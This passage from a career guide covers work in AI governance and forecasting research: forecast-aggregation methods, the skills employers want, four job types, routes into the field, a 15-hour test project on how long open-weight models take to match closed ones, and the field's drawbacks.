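The weighted arithmetic average is right when the probabilities come from models that can't both be true. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that present methods are enough for AGI. If they are, the analyst gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035, and if they aren't, 10%. The overall probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. A geometric average would give a different answer and so contradict the analyst's assumptions.

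The method used to combine forecasts often matters less than which forecasts are combined. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the average 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved these scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122, a bigger gain than switching methods produced.

The Good Judgment Project also pushed its pooled forecasts further from 50%, much as bot builders recalibrate theirs. The usual reasoning is that each forecaster is cautious because they have only part of the evidence, and pooling their forecasts keeps that caution even though the group has more evidence between them. Raising the pooled odds in the example to the power 1.5 would turn 23% into 14%. This helps only if the pooled forecasts have been too cautious.

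### What employers ask for

Employers look for different mixtures of the same skills. This table shows typical needs, based on 80,000 Hours' career guides and on interviews from a few years ago with a small number of people hiring in AI governance about what they wanted. Particular jobs may have other requirements.

| Skill | AI governance research group | Policy think tank | AI company governance team | Macrostrategy group |
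|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | Depth in one or two topics, such as chips or security | Enough to learn technical details quickly | How models work and could cause harm | Strong understanding of AI and where it may lead |
| Statistics and coding | Able to follow quantitative studies; coding mainly in technical posts | Comfortable with technical subjects | Mainly in technical posts | Useful for some questions |
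| Economics or policy knowledge | How governments and AI companies work | How one government makes decisions in practice | How the company makes decisions | Depth in a relevant subject, such as economics or philosophy |
| Choice of questions | Can set and carry out a research agenda | Can turn a broad goal into a workable proposal | Can work out what the company should do | Can find important questions that others have missed |
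| Clear writing | Explains and justifies new ideas | Produces decision memos at short notice | Explains policies to colleagues, often in person | Makes abstract arguments easy to follow |
| Dealing with officials | Most useful for policy proposals | Central | Central in some posts, but mostly with colleagues | Needed less often |

Government jobs vary even more. Someone who tests models needs technical skills, while someone who works with elected officials and their staff needs political judgement. Organisations that study forecasting methods are more like universities, and 80,000 Hours thinks a research career there would very probably require a PhD in psychology or another behavioural science.

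The people interviewed about hiring thought junior researchers often spent too long learning who works on what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up on the job. They wanted more people who knew concrete facts, such as what powers an agency has or how a past government regulated cybersecurity. They also thought many applicants underrated writing, which most people can improve faster than their reasoning.

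Technical researchers who could handle a badly defined question were especially scarce. One such question is how good decentralised AI training will get. Answering it includes deciding what "good" should mean and which answer would matter for policy, so it can't simply be handed to a contractor.

### Four kinds of job

Suppose a government wants to know whether to expand its AI testing centre. Four people might work on the question, and each would need different strengths.

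A data analyst measures how quickly AI systems are improving at dangerous tasks by collecting results, checking that they are comparable, fitting a trend and estimating the error. This job needs the most statistics and coding. A careful analyst would also notice when the newest models could already do nearly all the tasks, and would avoid drawing a smooth line through their scores.

A forecaster turns an official's worry into questions with deadlines and resolution criteria, then estimates the answers. The skills studied in the Good Judgment Project's experiments matter most for this work. AI systems now match the best people at answering clear short-range questions, so more of a forecaster's value may come from writing good questions and checking the AI's assumptions.

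A strategy researcher asks whether a larger centre would reduce the danger, what else the money could buy, and whether companies would cooperate. Much of the skill is deciding which of these questions could change the recommendation. Strategy researchers also have to work for weeks without clear feedback.

A policy adviser finds out who controls the budget, when they will decide and what they can legally do. For the American testing centre, a good adviser would have found the House rule that capped the sum. The adviser also writes the brief and answers the official's questions, often at a day's notice.

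In a small organisation one person may do two or three of these jobs, but few people are excellent at all of them. A newcomer can use the distinction to decide what to practise. For example, a congressional fellowship is probably a poor first step for someone who enjoys cleaning data and dislikes meetings.

### Routes in

Each route gives an employer different evidence about an applicant. The last two columns are judgements.

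| Route | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research fellowship | The applicant won a competitive place and finished a project with a mentor | Whether they can work without one |
| Policy fellowship or government post | They have seen how officials make decisions | Whether they can do original research |
| Graduate study | They can master a subject and complete a long project | Whether they can write for a busy official |
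| Public writing | How they reason, explain and respond to criticism | How much of the work was theirs |
| Forecasting record | They can estimate probabilities for clear questions | Whether they can choose questions or give advice |

80,000 Hours calls previous research experience the most important qualification for policy research, and says it can come from a job, a course or an independent project. Some research posts require a master's degree or PhD. Macrostrategy groups tend to care less about credentials, but an academic post in the subject requires a PhD.

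Fellowships such as the Horizon Fellowship, TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science's science and technology policy fellowships are a common way into American policy work. Many require an advanced degree, but some accept college graduates. MATS, a research training programme, runs a macrostrategy stream with Forethought. Short courses, such as BlueDot Impact's six-day course on AI governance, are a good way to learn the main debates, but finishing one is weak evidence that someone can do the research.

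People can also enter the field from related jobs in machine learning, security or regulation. Starting in one of these jobs is often sensible for someone who can't afford an unpaid project, because it pays them while they become an expert in something AI policy needs. Policy knowledge doesn't always apply in other countries, though, so a person who understands how the British government works may be much less useful in Washington.

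A forecaster's low Brier score may only mean that they chose easy questions, so the Good Judgment Project compared each person with others on the same questions. A dozen good forecasts would also be much weaker evidence of skill than the records the project used to choose its superforecasters. It chose them after a year in which 85 questions closed, and participants had attempted 48 on average.

An AI system could now make an applicant's forecasts for a few dollars and also write the reasons for them, so neither reliably shows the applicant's own skill. Employers would learn more from a short interview in which the applicant forecasts an unfamiliar question, especially if the interviewer introduces a new fact halfway through and watches how the estimate changes.

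### A 15-hour test project

80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 or 20 hours on a research question to find out whether the work suits you. One suitable question is how long a government has between a closed AI model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. The project needs only public data and involves a little of all four kinds of job.

1. **Choose a decision (1 hour).** Name an official or agency that could act on the answer. Write down what they might do if the lag were three months and what they might do if it were a year.
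2. **Collect the data (5 hours).** Pick one public test that one organisation has run on many closed and open-weight models. List each occasion when a closed model set a new record, and count the months until an open-weight model matched it.
3. **Make three forecasts (3 hours).** Choose events that will resolve within three months, such as whether an open-weight model will pass a certain score. Record a probability for each before asking an AI system, then record any change and the reason for it.
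4. **Write a two-page brief (4 hours).** State the recommendation, the evidence, the main doubt and what would change the advice.
5. **Get criticism (2 hours).** Send the brief to two people, including one who is likely to disagree, and revise it.

In the second step, it is easy to underestimate the lag by leaving out unfinished cases. Suppose open-weight models matched three records after 5, 6 and 7 months, and haven't yet matched a fourth after 10 months. The three completed cases average six months, but the fourth lag is already at least 10 months, so the average of all four must be at least seven.

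A mentor, or the newcomer, can judge the result against these criteria:

| Part | Good work | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The official would act differently if the lag were different | The brief only says that the issue is important |
| Data | Another person can reproduce the average from the spreadsheet | Scores from different testers appear in the same trend |
| Uncertainty | The brief gives a range and explains the unfinished cases | One precise number with no discussion of error |
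| Forecasts | Two strangers would agree on how each question resolved | The wording needs interpretation after the deadline |
| Advice | The recommendation follows from the lag and names a cost | The same advice would follow from any result |
| Use of AI | The author checked every source and can explain each choice | The author can't say why a number is there |

The results of the three forecasts shouldn't count for much, because luck could easily decide all of them. It's a better sign if a critic found a serious mistake and the author fixed it without having to start again. The newcomer should also ask whether they enjoyed the 15 hours, including the work on the spreadsheet.

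One project isn't enough to tell whether someone should change career. If a newcomer gets good feedback from people whose judgement they trust, a longer project or a fellowship application is a reasonable next step. If they have had no encouraging feedback after about a month and don't feel they're making progress, 80,000 Hours advises against spending much more time working on research by themselves. Some people in this position may do better with a mentor and colleagues.

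### Drawbacks

There are few jobs, especially in macrostrategy, where the teams are tiny and very selective. 80,000 Hours suggests trying AI governance or technical safety research first, since the questions are more concrete and the feedback is better. Independent research is possible, but someone working alone usually gets less criticism and has a harder time reaching people who could use the results.

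Feedback is slow in most of these jobs. A forecaster can score some predictions within three months, but a strategy researcher may wait years to see whether a government adopts an idea, and still not know whether the idea was good. This makes it easy to become more confident without becoming more accurate. Researchers could get some earlier feedback by adding a few short-range forecasts to each long paper, though accurate forecasts wouldn't show that the paper's main argument was right.

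Many of the nonprofit jobs depend on a small number of funders, and the 2026 dispute over forecasting grants shows that their support could shrink. The same funder may also pay for a person's fellowship, their first employer and the organisation that advised them to apply. For example, 80,000 Hours lists its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, among the organisations it recommends. A researcher who depends on one funder in this way may hesitate to publicly criticise its strategy, even if nobody has asked them not to. Applicants can ask how many funders an organisation has and how many months of spending its reserves would cover.

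A researcher at an AI company may see unpublished results and speak directly to the people who decide whether to release a model. But the company profits from releasing models, may control what the researcher can publish, and may pay the researcher partly in shares. 80,000 Hours also warns that working at a leading AI company could help it build more capable systems. Before accepting an offer, an applicant should ask who can block a publication and whether the governance team has ever delayed a release.

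Finally, the research may go unused. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that much of the work on AI governance could turn out to be useless. Researchers can reduce that risk by first finding a reader who has a decision to make. This is harder in macrostrategy, where the first readers are usually other researchers and grantmakers, and an idea may take years to reach anyone in government.
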